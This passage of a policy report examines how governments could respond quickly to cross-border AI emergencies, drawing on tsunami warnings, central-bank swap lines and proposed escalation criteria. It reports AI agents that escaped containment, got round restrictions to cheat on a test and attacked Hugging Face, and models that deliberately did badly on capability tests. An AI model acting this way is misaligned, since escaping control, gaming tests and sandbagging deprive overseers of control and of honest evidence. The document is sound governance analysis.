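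Such losses should be included in $C$. If a pause would also disrupt hospitals and cause $290 million of harm, the total cost rises to $300 million and the threshold rises from 1 to 30 per cent. Narrowing the pause is usually the better response. The Kill Switch Act's graduated steps, from slowing a system to shutting it down, would allow this, and so would a list of essential customers who keep a restricted service. The list has to be compiled before the emergency, because half an hour is too short to do it.

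Patients in another country are easier to overlook, because they don't vote for the official who gives the order. The June order withdrew two models worldwide without any other government's agreement. After about two weeks, the Commerce Department restored access for a list of named organisations, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. A foreign hospital that relied on the models would have depended on officials in Washington to put it on the list.

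### A system in a country that has not agreed

Suppose thieves have stolen an American model and are using it to attack hospitals in France from a data centre in a third country. The host government has not agreed to a shutdown. The American company cannot switch the model off, because it doesn't control the servers. French law may allow officials to act within minutes, but it cannot override the international rule that a state generally needs another state's consent to enforce its laws on that state's territory.

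One narrow exception is necessity. A state may plead it if breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and the breach does not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. The UN's International Law Commission set out these conditions in 2001. Attacks on hospitals might meet the first condition, but acting against the data centre might fail the second, because it may also serve the host's own hospitals. Governments disagree about how far the plea covers cyber operations, so an officer who relied on it would be taking a legal risk as well as a practical one.

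Sometimes a state can stop software abroad by acting at home. In 2019 French police took over a server in France that controlled malicious software called Retadup, and used it to make the software delete itself from more than 850,000 computers, most of them in Latin America. The operation drew little public protest, perhaps because the computers' owners were better off. It worked because the infected computers took instructions from a server that the police could lawfully seize. A stolen AI model running on its own servers may not depend on a central server like that.

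French officials would need to be much more certain of an emergency to justify breaking into the data centre. Suppose the operation costs $10 million and carries a 10 per cent risk that the host government takes it for an attack and retaliates, causing $5 billion of harm. The expected cost is then $510 million. If the operation would avert $1 billion of damage, officials would need to be more than 51 per cent sure that the emergency was real, compared with 1 per cent for a pause at home. They would also need to be sure they had identified the right servers.

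Consent given in advance would lower that threshold. Under a 2004 agreement, for example, the United States can ask Liberia for permission to board a Liberian-flagged ship suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. If Liberia acknowledges the request but does not answer within two hours, the United States may treat the silence as consent. Governments could adopt a similar rule for AI. A partner government would send evidence identifying a particular server, and if the host government did not reply within an hour, the local data centre would disconnect the server for a day. A local company would do the disconnecting, so no foreign agency would have to break in.

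This kind of rule helps when a host is slow to respond, but not when it refuses. Rivals may also decline to sign, because each would worry that the other could invent emergencies to shut down its companies. Limits on how often a partner can use the rule, and compensation for false claims, might ease that worry between friendly states, though probably not between the United States and China. If the host refuses, France can still block traffic from the data centre and cancel the stolen passwords without anyone's consent, but this protects the hospitals only until the thieves rent servers elsewhere.

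## Automated cross-border alerts and tsunami warning

France can block traffic from a hostile data centre without anyone's consent, but only once it knows about the attack. It could find out sooner through automated alerts, which are sent by a fixed procedure with little or no human decision. This removes most of $p$, the time a sender needs to decide on a message. The best-tested example is tsunami warning. Within about ten minutes of a large earthquake, alerts go out to countries all around the Pacific, including some that are hostile to each other.

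### Data, assessments and orders

People use the word "alert" for three acts. The first is sharing sensor data, such as seismometer readings. The second is issuing a threat assessment based on that data, for example that waves of one to three metres may reach Samoa. The third is ordering people to act, for example to leave the beach.

In the Pacific tsunami warning system, countries pool their data, regional centres issue assessments, and each government orders evacuations only for its own people. Machines can share data continuously because sharing requires no judgment. They can also produce an assessment from a formula, though it may be wrong. Governments keep the power to order evacuations because these orders disrupt people's lives and need legal authority.

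The centres have not always separated assessments from orders. The main one, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii, used to place countries under a tsunami "warning" or "watch". The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *User's Guide for the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center Enhanced Products* (2014) explains that this caused confusion when a country's own experts had chosen a different alert level. Since October 2014 the centre has forecast wave heights and left national authorities to set the alert level.

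An assessment can still trigger some actions automatically. Temblor's *2025 Kamchatka tsunami triggered rapid insurance payout in the South Pacific* describes an insurer of Pacific governments that pays out when the centre sends a threat message, without waiting for a damage inspection. A mistaken payment costs money but doesn't cause a needless evacuation.

### From the seabed to the beach

The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, part of UNESCO, coordinates the Pacific system. It set this up in 1965, five years after an earthquake off Chile caused a tsunami that killed people as far away as Japan. The United States runs the centre in Hawaii, and Japan runs another for the north-west Pacific. The commission's guide gives these typical times for the Hawaiian centre.

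| Minutes after the earthquake | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 | Shaking sets off alarms at the centre, which receives data from about 500 seismic stations |
| 8 | Analysts have a first estimate of the earthquake's place, depth and magnitude |
| 10 | The centre sends its first bulletin |
| 25 | A slower analysis shows how the fault moved |
| 35 | A computer model finishes forecasting the waves |
| 40 | The centre sends the forecast |
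| 15 to 120 | Coastal gauges and deep-ocean buoys show whether there is a tsunami and how large it is |

The centre's first bulletin follows a rule. If a shallow undersea earthquake has a magnitude of 7.1 to 7.5, the centre reports a possible threat to coasts within 300 km. The distance rises to 1,000 km for magnitudes of 7.6 to 7.8, and at 7.9 or above the bulletin covers every coast the waves could reach within three hours. The system is not fully automatic, because analysts check the measurements and can depart from the rule, but they don't have to ask a foreign ministry before sending the bulletin.

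The bulletin goes to a designated office in each country, called a tsunami warning focal point, which is staffed day and night. Because the contact is an office, it stays in place when an official changes jobs. The office passes the bulletin to the national authorities, who decide whether to evacuate.

### Four tsunamis

| Event | First assessment | First waves | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Ocean, December 2004 | About 15 minutes, but sent only to Pacific countries | Under half an hour in Sumatra, about two hours in Sri Lanka | More than 230,000 dead |
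| Japan, March 2011 | 3 minutes, much too low | About 15 minutes at the nearest coast | About 20,000 dead or missing |
| Tonga, January 2022 | Existing rules did not cover a volcano | Within about half an hour in Tonga | A few dead in Tonga, two in Peru |
| Kamchatka, July 2025 | Under 10 minutes, too low | Nearly six hours in Hawaii | Flooding in Russia, but no known drownings |

In 2004 the Indian Ocean had no warning system, and that year's tsunami killed people in 14 countries, according to GKToday's *Tsunami Warning System*. Analysts in Hawaii noticed the earthquake but underestimated it, and they had no list of contacts around the Indian Ocean. The waves took about two hours to reach Sri Lanka, which would have been enough time to clear many beaches. Even a late, improvised warning could help. The waves took most of a working day to reach East Africa, and Kenyan officials who had heard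 the news cleared beaches in time. One person died in Kenya, compared with nearly 300 in Somalia.

In 2011 Japan had perhaps the best warning system in the world, but its fast first estimate of the earthquake's magnitude was much too low. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013) says that three minutes after the earthquake, the agency put the magnitude at 7.9. The true magnitude was 9.0, which means about 45 times as much energy. The agency's quick method relied on rapid shaking, which hardly increases once an earthquake passes magnitude 8. A slower method should have corrected the error after 15 minutes, but the shaking had exceeded the range of most of the instruments it required.

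The agency therefore forecast waves of three metres in Iwate, where they exceeded eight. It suspects some people stayed because they expected the seawalls to hold. It raised the forecast after 28 minutes, but the first waves had already reached the nearest coast. One Japanese observatory had calculated a magnitude of 9.0 within ten minutes, but the agency could not have used the result because the calculation was not part of the routine, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *Correct magnitude of March 11 quake not used in tsunami warnings*.

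Since 2013 the agency has assumed the largest plausible magnitude whenever a big earthquake is hard to measure. It also describes the expected wave as "huge" instead of giving a height. It prefers to overestimate at first because a power cut may stop people from receiving an upward correction.

A volcanic explosion caused the Tonga tsunami. It shook the ground about as much as a magnitude 5.8 earthquake, well below the Hawaiian centre's threshold of 6.5 for issuing a bulletin. It also sent a pressure wave through the air, which raised waves in distant seas hours before an ordinary tsunami could have arrived. Japan's agency at first expected no damage, and issued a warning only after a 1.2-metre wave had reached one of the country's southern islands. In Peru, about 10,000 km from the volcano, two people drowned at a beach that the authorities had not closed. Sea-level gauges can detect a tsunami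 whatever its cause, but only when it reaches them, so they can't give advance warning to the places where they are installed.

In July 2025 the Hawaiian centre's first estimate was again too low. It put the earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula at magnitude 8.0 and named only coasts within 300 km. According to McCreery, in *PTWC Response as a PTWS TSP*, the centre raised the figure to 8.7 after 52 minutes and had a forecast for the whole Pacific after an hour and 43 minutes. The final magnitude was 8.8, which means the earthquake released about 16 times as much energy as the first estimate implied.

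The error did little harm this time because distant coasts had hours to spare. McCreery's *PTWC Response as a US TWC* records that Hawaii received a full warning after 78 minutes, and the first wave arrived about four and a half hours later. Coasts close to the earthquake had no time for corrections. Nobody died in the Russian port of Severo-Kurilsk. UNDRR's *A unified oceanic commitment to tsunami preparedness* reports that sirens sounded there within minutes and residents went uphill before waves of up to five metres hit the harbour.

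### Needless evacuations and the last mile

According to the commission's guide, most places warned under the old procedures never had a destructive wave. About three quarters of Hawaii's evacuations between 1948 and the 1990s proved unnecessary, and one in 1986 cost roughly $30 million, largely in lost wages and business. People can also die while evacuating. In 2025 a woman in Japan died when her car went off a cliff as she fled a tsunami that did little damage there.

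Better sensors reduce these costs. In November 2003, deep-ocean buoys showed that a tsunami from Alaska was small, and the centre cancelled its warning before Hawaii had evacuated, saving an estimated $68 million. Milder alerts also cost less when they prove unnecessary. IBTimes UK's *Tsunami, Earthquake Warning In Hawaii Called Off* reported that a smaller earthquake nine days before the large Kamchatka one led to a tsunami watch in Hawaii, which the centre lifted in under 40 minutes.

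A tsunami bulletin can protect people on the beach only if the warning reaches them, a step that emergency planners call the last mile. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's *29 July 2025 M8.8 Kamchatka Earthquake and Tsunami* (2025), a survey of 30 member states, found that most bulletins reached governments in about four minutes. Of the 26 countries that gave a time, 16 acted within half an hour. Some of the long delays may be mistakes. The survey lists 754 minutes for Fiji, but Fiji's own log shows a first notice 34 minutes after the earthquake, exactly twelve hours less.

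Getting warnings from government offices to the public was harder. Kiribati had trouble reaching islands with little or no network coverage, and parts of the United States had no sirens. Even people who receive a warning may not evacuate. PreventionWeb's *The 2025 Kamchatka tsunami and the power of preparedness* reports that Japan evacuated more than 1.9 million people, while Japan's answers to the survey add up to 24,891. The larger number probably counts people officials told to leave, and the smaller one those who reached shelters. If so, about one in 76 went to a shelter, though many others may have found high ground by themselves.

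Acting on an alert should be easier in one respect during an AI emergency than during a tsunami, since a machine can receive the alert and block a hostile server, while a tsunami warning requires people to leave home. But many hospitals and small firms have nobody who could set this up.

### Whether AI meets the same conditions

Fast equipment is only a small part of why tsunami alerts cross borders easily. Anyone with a seismometer can detect a large earthquake, and nobody is to blame for it. Countries share their sensors and practise together, and the bulletins leave each government free to decide what to do. Malaysia detected the 2025 Kamchatka earthquake within five minutes, so Russia could not have hidden it. The American centre routinely sent its bulletins to Russia and China.

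The early signs of an AI emergency are often inside a company's systems. In the July 2026 incident, they were messages between agents in OpenAI's systems and, later, traces in Hugging Face's logs. No foreign government could have measured either. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents, but it relies on news articles, so it can only record incidents after the press reports them. Its AI-generated entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, classed the attack as a disruption of critical infrastructure. That classification is debatable, and a foreign government that received it as an automatic alert might well overreact.

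Blame is probably the biggest obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from an industry body, warns that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive advantage, and warns against information-sharing schemes that trigger a legal duty to report. American aviation has dealt with this by usually sparing pilots a penalty if they promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential scheme run by NASA.

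In March 2025 the AI companies in the Forum agreed to share information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities. By May 2026 six companies were taking part, all American or American-owned, and the Forum was still exploring how to include governments. Governments could also build something closer to a seismometer by placing decoy servers in many countries and pooling records of what attacks them. Those records would not reveal any company's secrets. The decoys would detect agents that search widely for victims, but could easily miss an attack on a single company.

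The tsunami warning system's regular practice is easier to copy. Pacific countries hold joint exercises, and between them staff respond to a dozen or more earthquakes of magnitude 7 or above in a typical year. An AI alert channel would need similarly regular use, because one that sits unused for three years may fail without anyone noticing. If governments were willing to accept the embarrassment, they could keep the channel in use by reporting minor incidents to each other.

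The easiest condition to meet is leaving each government free to decide. An AI alert could report that certain servers are attacking hospitals without naming a culprit or recommending a response. Even so, it could make a government's own message harder to get across. Australia complained of this in 2025, when its experts found no threat to their coast but the Hawaiian centre's public bulletins mentioned a marine threat.

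### What a machine could send

Three kinds of AI alert look simple enough to send automatically.

| Alert | What a recipient could do | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of misuse, such as the address of an attacking server | Block the server and search old logs for it | Which attacks the sender has noticed |
| Outage data | Check whether its own services are failing in the same way | Weak points in the sender's infrastructure |
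| A bare flag that an incident is under way | Check its systems and prepare to take a call | That the sender has a problem |

Signs of misuse are the most useful of these, and cybersecurity already has standard formats for them. Since 2016 the American government has run a service that passes such data between machines, including those of some foreign partners. But it depends on a few large contributors. Government inspectors reported in 2024 that the volume of data shared had fallen by 93 per cent in two years, mainly because one agency had stopped sharing.

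Outage data come closest to the tsunami model, since outsiders can often see for themselves that a service has stopped responding. But outsiders can learn little about the cause from these data. In the first minutes, the outages from CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update could have looked like a worldwide attack.

A flag with no details reveals the least information but is also the least useful. If OpenAI's systems had sent one automatically when the company opened a security incident on 5 July 2026, Hugging Face would have received it more than three days before the first reconstructed action against Hugging Face's systems, but would have had no reason to think it was the target. Tsunami models can forecast which coasts the waves will reach and when, but nobody can yet forecast where an escaped agent will go. To be useful, the flag would have needed to include at least the network addresses the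 agents were using.

Current proposals standardise reports more than they automate alerts. The system described in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns one form into a machine-readable report and can send it to several developers and databases at once, but a person still has to notice the flaw and fill in the form. The paper found that existing forms range from 7 to 53 questions, so a report written for one organisation may be of little use to another.

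A group of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, in August 2026. Members would tell affected organisations about an incident as soon as possible and send the exchange a confidential report within four business days, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). By comparison, the attack on Hugging Face lasted four and a half days. Members would have to report incidents whether or not anyone intended them, which may make reporting less shameful, but the draft offers no legal protection to companies that report. Governments could join only as "non-controlling observers".

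SAFE might also publish machine-readable detection rules, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Companies could load these into their security systems, as they already do with lists of known viruses. That would speed up defence against the next attack of the same kind, but neither SAFE nor FLARE-AI would alert governments to an attack in progress.

The tsunami record suggests two precautions for AI alerts. A trigger should respond to effects as well as known causes, since rules written for earthquakes missed the tsunami caused by the volcano. The first message should also include its uncertainty, because early counts of infected machines will tend to be too low, as early estimates of earthquake magnitude do. Japan's remedy of assuming the worst is riskier for AI, because a false tsunami alarm wastes a few hours, while a government that prepares for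 a huge cyberattack may frighten the country it suspects.

### When the recipient is a rival

Unlike a tsunami bulletin, an AI alert might be useful as a weapon. If Washington automatically told Beijing about a flaw that an AI system was exploiting, Chinese hackers could use the flaw against companies that had not yet fixed it. If the alert described how a model had escaped its test, Chinese developers might learn how to build a more capable one. The United States could exploit Chinese alerts in the same ways.

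The danger from revealing a flaw depends on whether attackers or defenders are quicker. Let $t_e$ be the time a rival needs to turn the alert into a working attack, and $t_f$ the time defenders need to install a fix. The rival then has

$$\max(0,\; t_f - t_e)$$

in which to attack. If the rival needs 19 hours, as one researcher did with the PHP flaws of October 2026, and the defenders need ten, the alert gives it nothing. If a slow hospital needs three days, the rival has 53 hours. AI is likely to shorten $t_e$, so flaws will become more dangerous to share unless defenders speed up as well.

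PHP's maintainers gave notice of their fixes without describing the flaws, which was a reasonable compromise. An automatic alert could likewise include an attacking server's address, which the attackers already know, and leave out the flaw until a fix is available. People would then decide when to release the rest.

The Pacific system also makes its basic text public but sends detailed maps only to the national contacts, to avoid confusing the public. Doing the same with AI alerts would help keep their details from criminals, but not from a rival government that is itself one of the contacts. To keep details from that rival, the sender has to leave them out of the alert. Some alerts would then be so bare that the rival could do little with them except call the sender.

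Even an alert that looks harmless can help an attacker who is already inside a network. If the rival's own agency is running the attack and the alert lists the servers that defenders have identified, the agency learns which servers to abandon. The sender might accept this when blocking the servers quickly protects many victims, but not when it is trying to watch a spy. An automatic system therefore needs a way for a person to withhold an alert, and the other side has to expect that some alerts will be withheld.

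A rival could also send false alerts, for instance to make a foreign company shut down its best model. The recipient can limit the damage by letting an unconfirmed alert trigger only minor steps, such as searching its logs or blocking one address for an hour.

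## Procedures agreed before a crisis

An alert is more useful if its recipient already knows what to do. A standing protocol is a procedure, agreed before a crisis, that sets out who does what when a stated trigger occurs. The slow negotiation is done in advance so that, in an emergency, officials only have to recognise the trigger and carry out the steps. This removes most of the consultation time, $c$, from the response and leaves assessment and action.

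Predelegation determines who may act, alerting determines who hears about the event, and a protocol specifies what they do next. Suppose a duty officer is alerted that a local server is attacking foreign hospitals, and has the authority to disconnect it. The officer may still be unsure whether to use that authority yet. Under a protocol, the officer would disconnect the server for a day, preserve its contents for investigators and call the other government within two hours.

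### The central banks' swap lines

Central banks have a standing protocol, the currency swap line, that worked under pressure. Many banks outside the United States borrow and lend in dollars. If nobody will lend them dollars, their own central bank has trouble helping because it cannot create dollars. Under a swap line, the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, gives dollars to another central bank, such as the European Central Bank (ECB), in exchange for its currency. The two reverse the exchange on a set date at the same rate, and the ECB pays interest. The ECB lends the dollars to European banks and bears the loss if one of them fails to repay.

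Dollar lending between banks began to seize up on 9 August 2007. The Federal Reserve announced swap lines with the ECB and the Swiss central bank four months later, on 12 December. Drafting the contracts probably wasn't the main obstacle, since the Federal Reserve and the ECB had improvised a 30-day line within two days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. It was less obvious in 2007 how serious the dollar shortage was. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the Federal Reserve added more lines until it had 14 partners. The lines expired in February 2010, but the Federal Reserve reopened several of them three months later in response to the Greek debt crisis. In October 2013 the Federal Reserve and the central banks of the euro area, Britain, Japan, Switzerland and Canada made their lines permanent.

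When Covid-19 caused another rush for dollars, these six banks had little left to decide.

| Matter | Settled by 2013 | Decided in March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can draw dollars | Five central banks | Whether to add others |
| Contract and exchange rate | In force | Nothing |
| Who bears the loss if a bank fails to repay | The central bank that lent it the dollars | Nothing |
| Amount | No fixed limit | Nothing |
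| Price | A margin above a market interest rate | Cut the margin from 0.5 to 0.25 percentage points |
| Length of loans | One week, in regular use | Add loans of 84 days |

They announced the changes on Sunday 15 March. On Wednesday the ECB lent about $112 billion.

On 19 March the Federal Reserve also opened temporary lines to nine other central banks, the same nine whose earlier lines had ended in 2010. The Bank of Korea held its first dollar auction on 31 March, twelve days after the announcement, whereas the ECB had needed three days. The nine-day difference is a rough measure of the time a standing arrangement saves, although South Korea's need may have been less urgent.

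The swap lines have no numerical trigger. A central bank that needs dollars asks for them, so nobody has to agree on what counts as a crisis. But the permanent members are close allies, and China's central bank has no swap line with the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve also holds foreign currency until it gets its dollars back, and responding to a dollar shortage doesn't require working out who attacked whom.

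### Eight criteria for AI incidents

Governments have no comparable arrangement for AI. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, and that developers write and practise escalation protocols. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose such criteria. They started with 27 candidates from AI laws and fields such as health and finance, and kept eight. The eight form a sequence of questions that ends in escalation to other governments, a milder alert or no action.

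| | Question | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did an AI system help cause the incident? | Continue |
| 2 | Is the system in scope? | Continue |
| 3 | Has one of three immediate conditions occurred? | Escalate |
| 4 | Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? | Assess them together |
| 5 | Has a recognised kind of harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Escalate |
| 6 | Does the incident's spread across borders require international coordination? | Escalate |
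| 7 | Does irreversible harm have consequences for other countries? | Escalate |
| 8 | Has a near miss revealed a weakness that other systems may share? | Alert |

A "no" to either of the first two questions normally ends the process. After that, a "no" leads to the next question.

The third criterion includes three immediate conditions. The first is that an AI system has given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is that someone has stolen the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained. The last is that a developer has no confirmed ability to intervene in a system, correct it or shut it down. None requires proof of harm, because a company that discovers a theft may never see what the thieves do with the model.

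Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten real incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The criteria worked best on single, severe events in which AI's role was easy to trace. They worked less well on harm that builds up over thousands of conversations, partly because the severity scale has no good measure of psychological distress.

The tests also show how much judgement the criteria require. The framework excludes no field of use, yet a military targeting case was ruled out of scope in the test. The paper also gives two explanations of why the Grok images led to escalation. In one passage their combined severity was enough, while in another they reached only level 3 and were escalated because the harm crossed borders. Researchers gave these inconsistent answers without time pressure, so officials in a hurry probably will too.

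### An incident run through the criteria

Suppose a Canadian company sells AI agents that manage hospital freezers. At 1 a.m. on a Saturday, a faulty update causes the agents to switch off freezers to save electricity, and vaccines begin to spoil. Most of the customers are in Canada, but a reseller has also supplied hospitals in Ireland. The company starts working through the criteria when the first complaint arrives.

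| | What the company has to find out | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the agents may be at fault | Yes, with low confidence | 2 hours |
| 2 | Whether hospital freezers are in scope | Yes | None |
| 3 | Whether it can stop every agent | Yes, once the last one confirms | 4 hours |
| 4 | Whether similar failures have occurred recently | No | 1 hour |
| 5 | How much has spoiled, and whether patients suffered | Level 3 | 24 hours |
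| 6 | Whether the harm has reached another country | Yes, when the reseller replies | 10 hours |

The company escalates the incident after 41 hours. By then it has long since stopped the agents, but the Irish hospitals still need the warning, because a spoiled vaccine can look just like a good one.

Most of the delay comes from taking the questions in order. If the company pursued criteria 3 to 7 at the same time, it could escalate as soon as one of them justified it:

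$$T = t_1 + t_2 + \min_{i \in Y} t_i$$

Here $t_i$ is the time needed to answer question $i$, and $Y$ is the set of criteria from 3 to 7 that would lead to escalation. In this case $T$ is $2 + 0 + 10 = 12$ hours, which saves 29 hours.

The company could save more time by reading the third criterion strictly. For four hours it doesn't know whether it can stop every agent, so it lacks confirmed ability to do so. It would escalate at once on a strict reading, but could wait for the last agent to reply on a looser one. A protocol could remove this ambiguity by treating control as lost if the developer can't confirm it within 30 minutes. The company would then escalate after two and a half hours. The rule would also produce false alarms, because many developers would regain control shortly after the deadline.

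Gomez and colleagues do not specify which institutions would be responsible for what. After 41 hours the company would know the incident was international, but it might not know which institution to contact.

### Plans for the response

Once governments have recognised an emergency, they need agreed steps to take. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), proposes that governments settle the scope, main obligations and wording of a draft agreement in advance. They could combine the draft's modules to suit the crisis, and existing bodies would enforce the agreement. Crossing a "red line", such as using AI to design a biological weapon, would activate particular procedures.

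One precedent for drafting a treaty in advance is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigerators. An American-led draft had been ready for years before governments were willing to adopt it. This suggests that a finished text speeds up a treaty once the politics allow one. It is weaker evidence about emergencies, because the amendment took effect only in 2019. Governments with a draft must also still decide whether to sign it, which is the hardest part, whereas the central banks' swap contracts were already in force in March 2020.

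Governments also have to be able to carry out what they agree. Mengesha and colleagues propose checking this with capability-based planning. Planners first collect scenarios that differ in chosen respects, such as whether anyone intended the harm. They then list capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each scenario, they judge whether a capability would help, whether a government could use it without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it.

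In the pilot study, some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. Suppose each of the 12 has a 90 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that all of them work is

$$0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$$

For the whole response to have a 90 per cent chance of success, each capability would need a chance of about 99.1 per cent. The ratings are tentative, but the calculation shows why a plan can look sound in every part and still fail. Mengesha and colleagues suggest starting by naming a lead institution for each type of crisis, which needs few resources. Their method doesn't set triggers, so it would complement the eight criteria.

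Gruetzemacher matches the response to the kind of loss of control. For accidents, such as agents escalating in response to each other, he recommends automatic circuit breakers that can be reset quickly. If an AI system is deliberately working against its operators, he recommends measures that escalate with the danger, from closer monitoring and isolation, to cutting off networks and computing power, to shutting down power grids. Responders should remove the threat before lifting any of these measures, because hidden copies of the system might otherwise start again.

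Choosing between the two plans could take time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 deliberately got round restrictions to cheat on a test, and officials could have argued for days about whether that was an accident or a rebellion. Gruetzemacher largely leaves detection and verification aside. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) addresses that earlier stage and proposes warning levels from 0, when AI systems show no signs of loss of control, to 5, when control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work. These levels could help governments agree on how worried to be, but the paper leaves concrete measures for reducing the risk to later publications.

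### What exercises have found

Several organisations have simulated AI emergencies. The Institute for Security and Technology ran one simulation at a symposium in Washington on 8 April 2025. Participants played American agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments, including China's. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. They later received signs of foreign interference and hints that China had developed artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The teams struggled to verify the intelligence and to choose a proportionate response. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes a participant, Peter Huang, who said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. He also doubted that anyone could write one that covered them all.

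The simulation was one of two exercises that IST ran to test whether policymakers knew too little about loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the exercises exposed a gap in understanding, but a discussion among invited participants can't establish how common that gap is.

A later set of exercises comes closer to a repeated experiment because it put the same kind of crisis to 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). The officials played cabinet members whose government had funded FlowGPT, a fictional model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. In the second round, a rival model became available for anyone to download, so pressuring one company no longer helped.

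Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also depended on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was, and international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. These findings support premise 2 and the case for agreeing on triggers beforehand.

American exercises support the same conclusion. In a series run by RAND, participants play the committee of senior officials that advises the president on national security. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that after an exercise about a "robot insurgency", participants wanted faster technical analysis, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan written before the crisis. In June 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA held its first AI exercise with companies, a four-hour session mainly about sharing information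 and working together, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that participants said an attack on an AI system would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack.

Role-play is good at finding gaps, such as a telephone number that nobody has or a rule that two ministries read differently. But the organisers set the pace, and they usually tell the players that something has happened, so the exercise doesn't test detection. Officials may also offer help in a game that they would refuse if giving it required a real sacrifice. Players who had no plan sometimes say afterwards that they wanted one, but this is only weak evidence that a plan would have worked. A better test would give a protocol to half the teams, put all of them through the same scenario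 and compare how long each group took to reach a sensible first step.

### How protocols could fail

A trigger fixed in advance may miss a new kind of event. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people spreading Covid-19 without symptoms, as Mengesha and colleagues note. Central banks had designed the swap lines during a crisis over American mortgages, but they also worked in the pandemic because a shortage of dollars calls for the same remedy whatever causes it.

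This is another reason to base AI triggers on effects, such as the loss of hospital services in two countries. AI protocols could also copy the swap lines more closely and let any member start the procedure by asking. The first steps should then be minor, as with unconfirmed alerts, in case a member abuses this option.

A known threshold also gives people an incentive to stay just below it. A state could keep each cyberattack small enough to avoid escalation. The fourth criterion is meant to catch this by combining related incidents, but only if they occur close together. For incidents with a shared technical cause, such as the same flawed model, the window is about 30 days, so an attacker who waits longer than that between attacks would escape it.

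A score that fades gradually would be harder to avoid. Let $s_i$ be the severity of incident $i$ and $t_i$ the number of days since it happened. If incidents lose half their weight every 90 days, the score is

$$S = \sum_i s_i \cdot 2^{-t_i/90}$$

Suppose each attack has a severity of 1 and governments escalate when the score reaches 3. An attacker who strikes every 31 days reaches a score of 2.9 with the fourth attack and 3.3 with the fifth. To stay below 3 indefinitely, the attacker has to wait about 53 days between attacks. The attacker can still exploit the rule, but does less harm because this spacing allows roughly seven attacks a year instead of twelve.

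AI systems may exploit thresholds too. Gomez and colleagues cite research in which models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. A trigger that depends on a single test is therefore unreliable, and continuously monitoring systems in use would be safer.

Plans also fail when nobody practises or updates them. Before March 2020 the ECB held a dollar auction every week, even when banks wanted hardly any dollars, so its staff knew the routine. American emergency planners kept using a set of fifteen scenarios from the mid-2000s, twelve of them about terrorism, long after the threats had changed. An AI protocol would become outdated faster. An expiry date would push governments to revise it, though they might let it lapse instead.

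The most serious objection to procedures agreed in advance is that states may not keep their promises under pressure. In late February 2020, Italy asked for masks through the EU's Civil Protection Mechanism, a standing procedure for sharing emergency help. On 10 March, its ambassador to the EU complained that no member state had responded. France and Germany had meanwhile restricted mask exports. On 15 March, however, the central banks activated their improved swap lines without trouble.

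Much of the difference probably comes from what the helper had to give up. The Federal Reserve can create dollars, and lending them abroad protected American markets by keeping foreign banks from having to sell assets in a hurry. A government that sent masks to Italy, however, had fewer for its own hospitals.

By the same reasoning, governments should be fairly willing to share an attacking server's address or disconnect a rented machine, but they will be much less willing to shut down their leading company's best model. In the European exercises, acting against the developer of FlowGPT meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset that the state had paid for. Companies face similar pressure from competitors. Mengesha and colleagues point out that under Anthropic's 2026 safety policy, any slowdown depends on rivals taking measures that Anthropic can verify.

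Blame also makes promises harder to keep. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that disputes over the origin of Covid-19 helped prevent governments from seeing it as a shared threat, whereas the 2008 financial crisis hurt the major powers alike. An AI emergency could resemble either. If a protocol's first steps are the same for an attack and an accident, two rivals can at least begin them while still arguing about which one occurred.

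## What slow diplomacy can still do

Even with good protocols, some AI emergencies will do all their damage before two governments have spoken to each other. The governments will still have to decide whether to retaliate, whom to blame, who should pay and what to change, and diplomacy can influence those decisions because they take anywhere from days to years. Premise 3, that a response slower than the event cannot change its outcome, is right only about the damage already done.

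### The political crisis after the event

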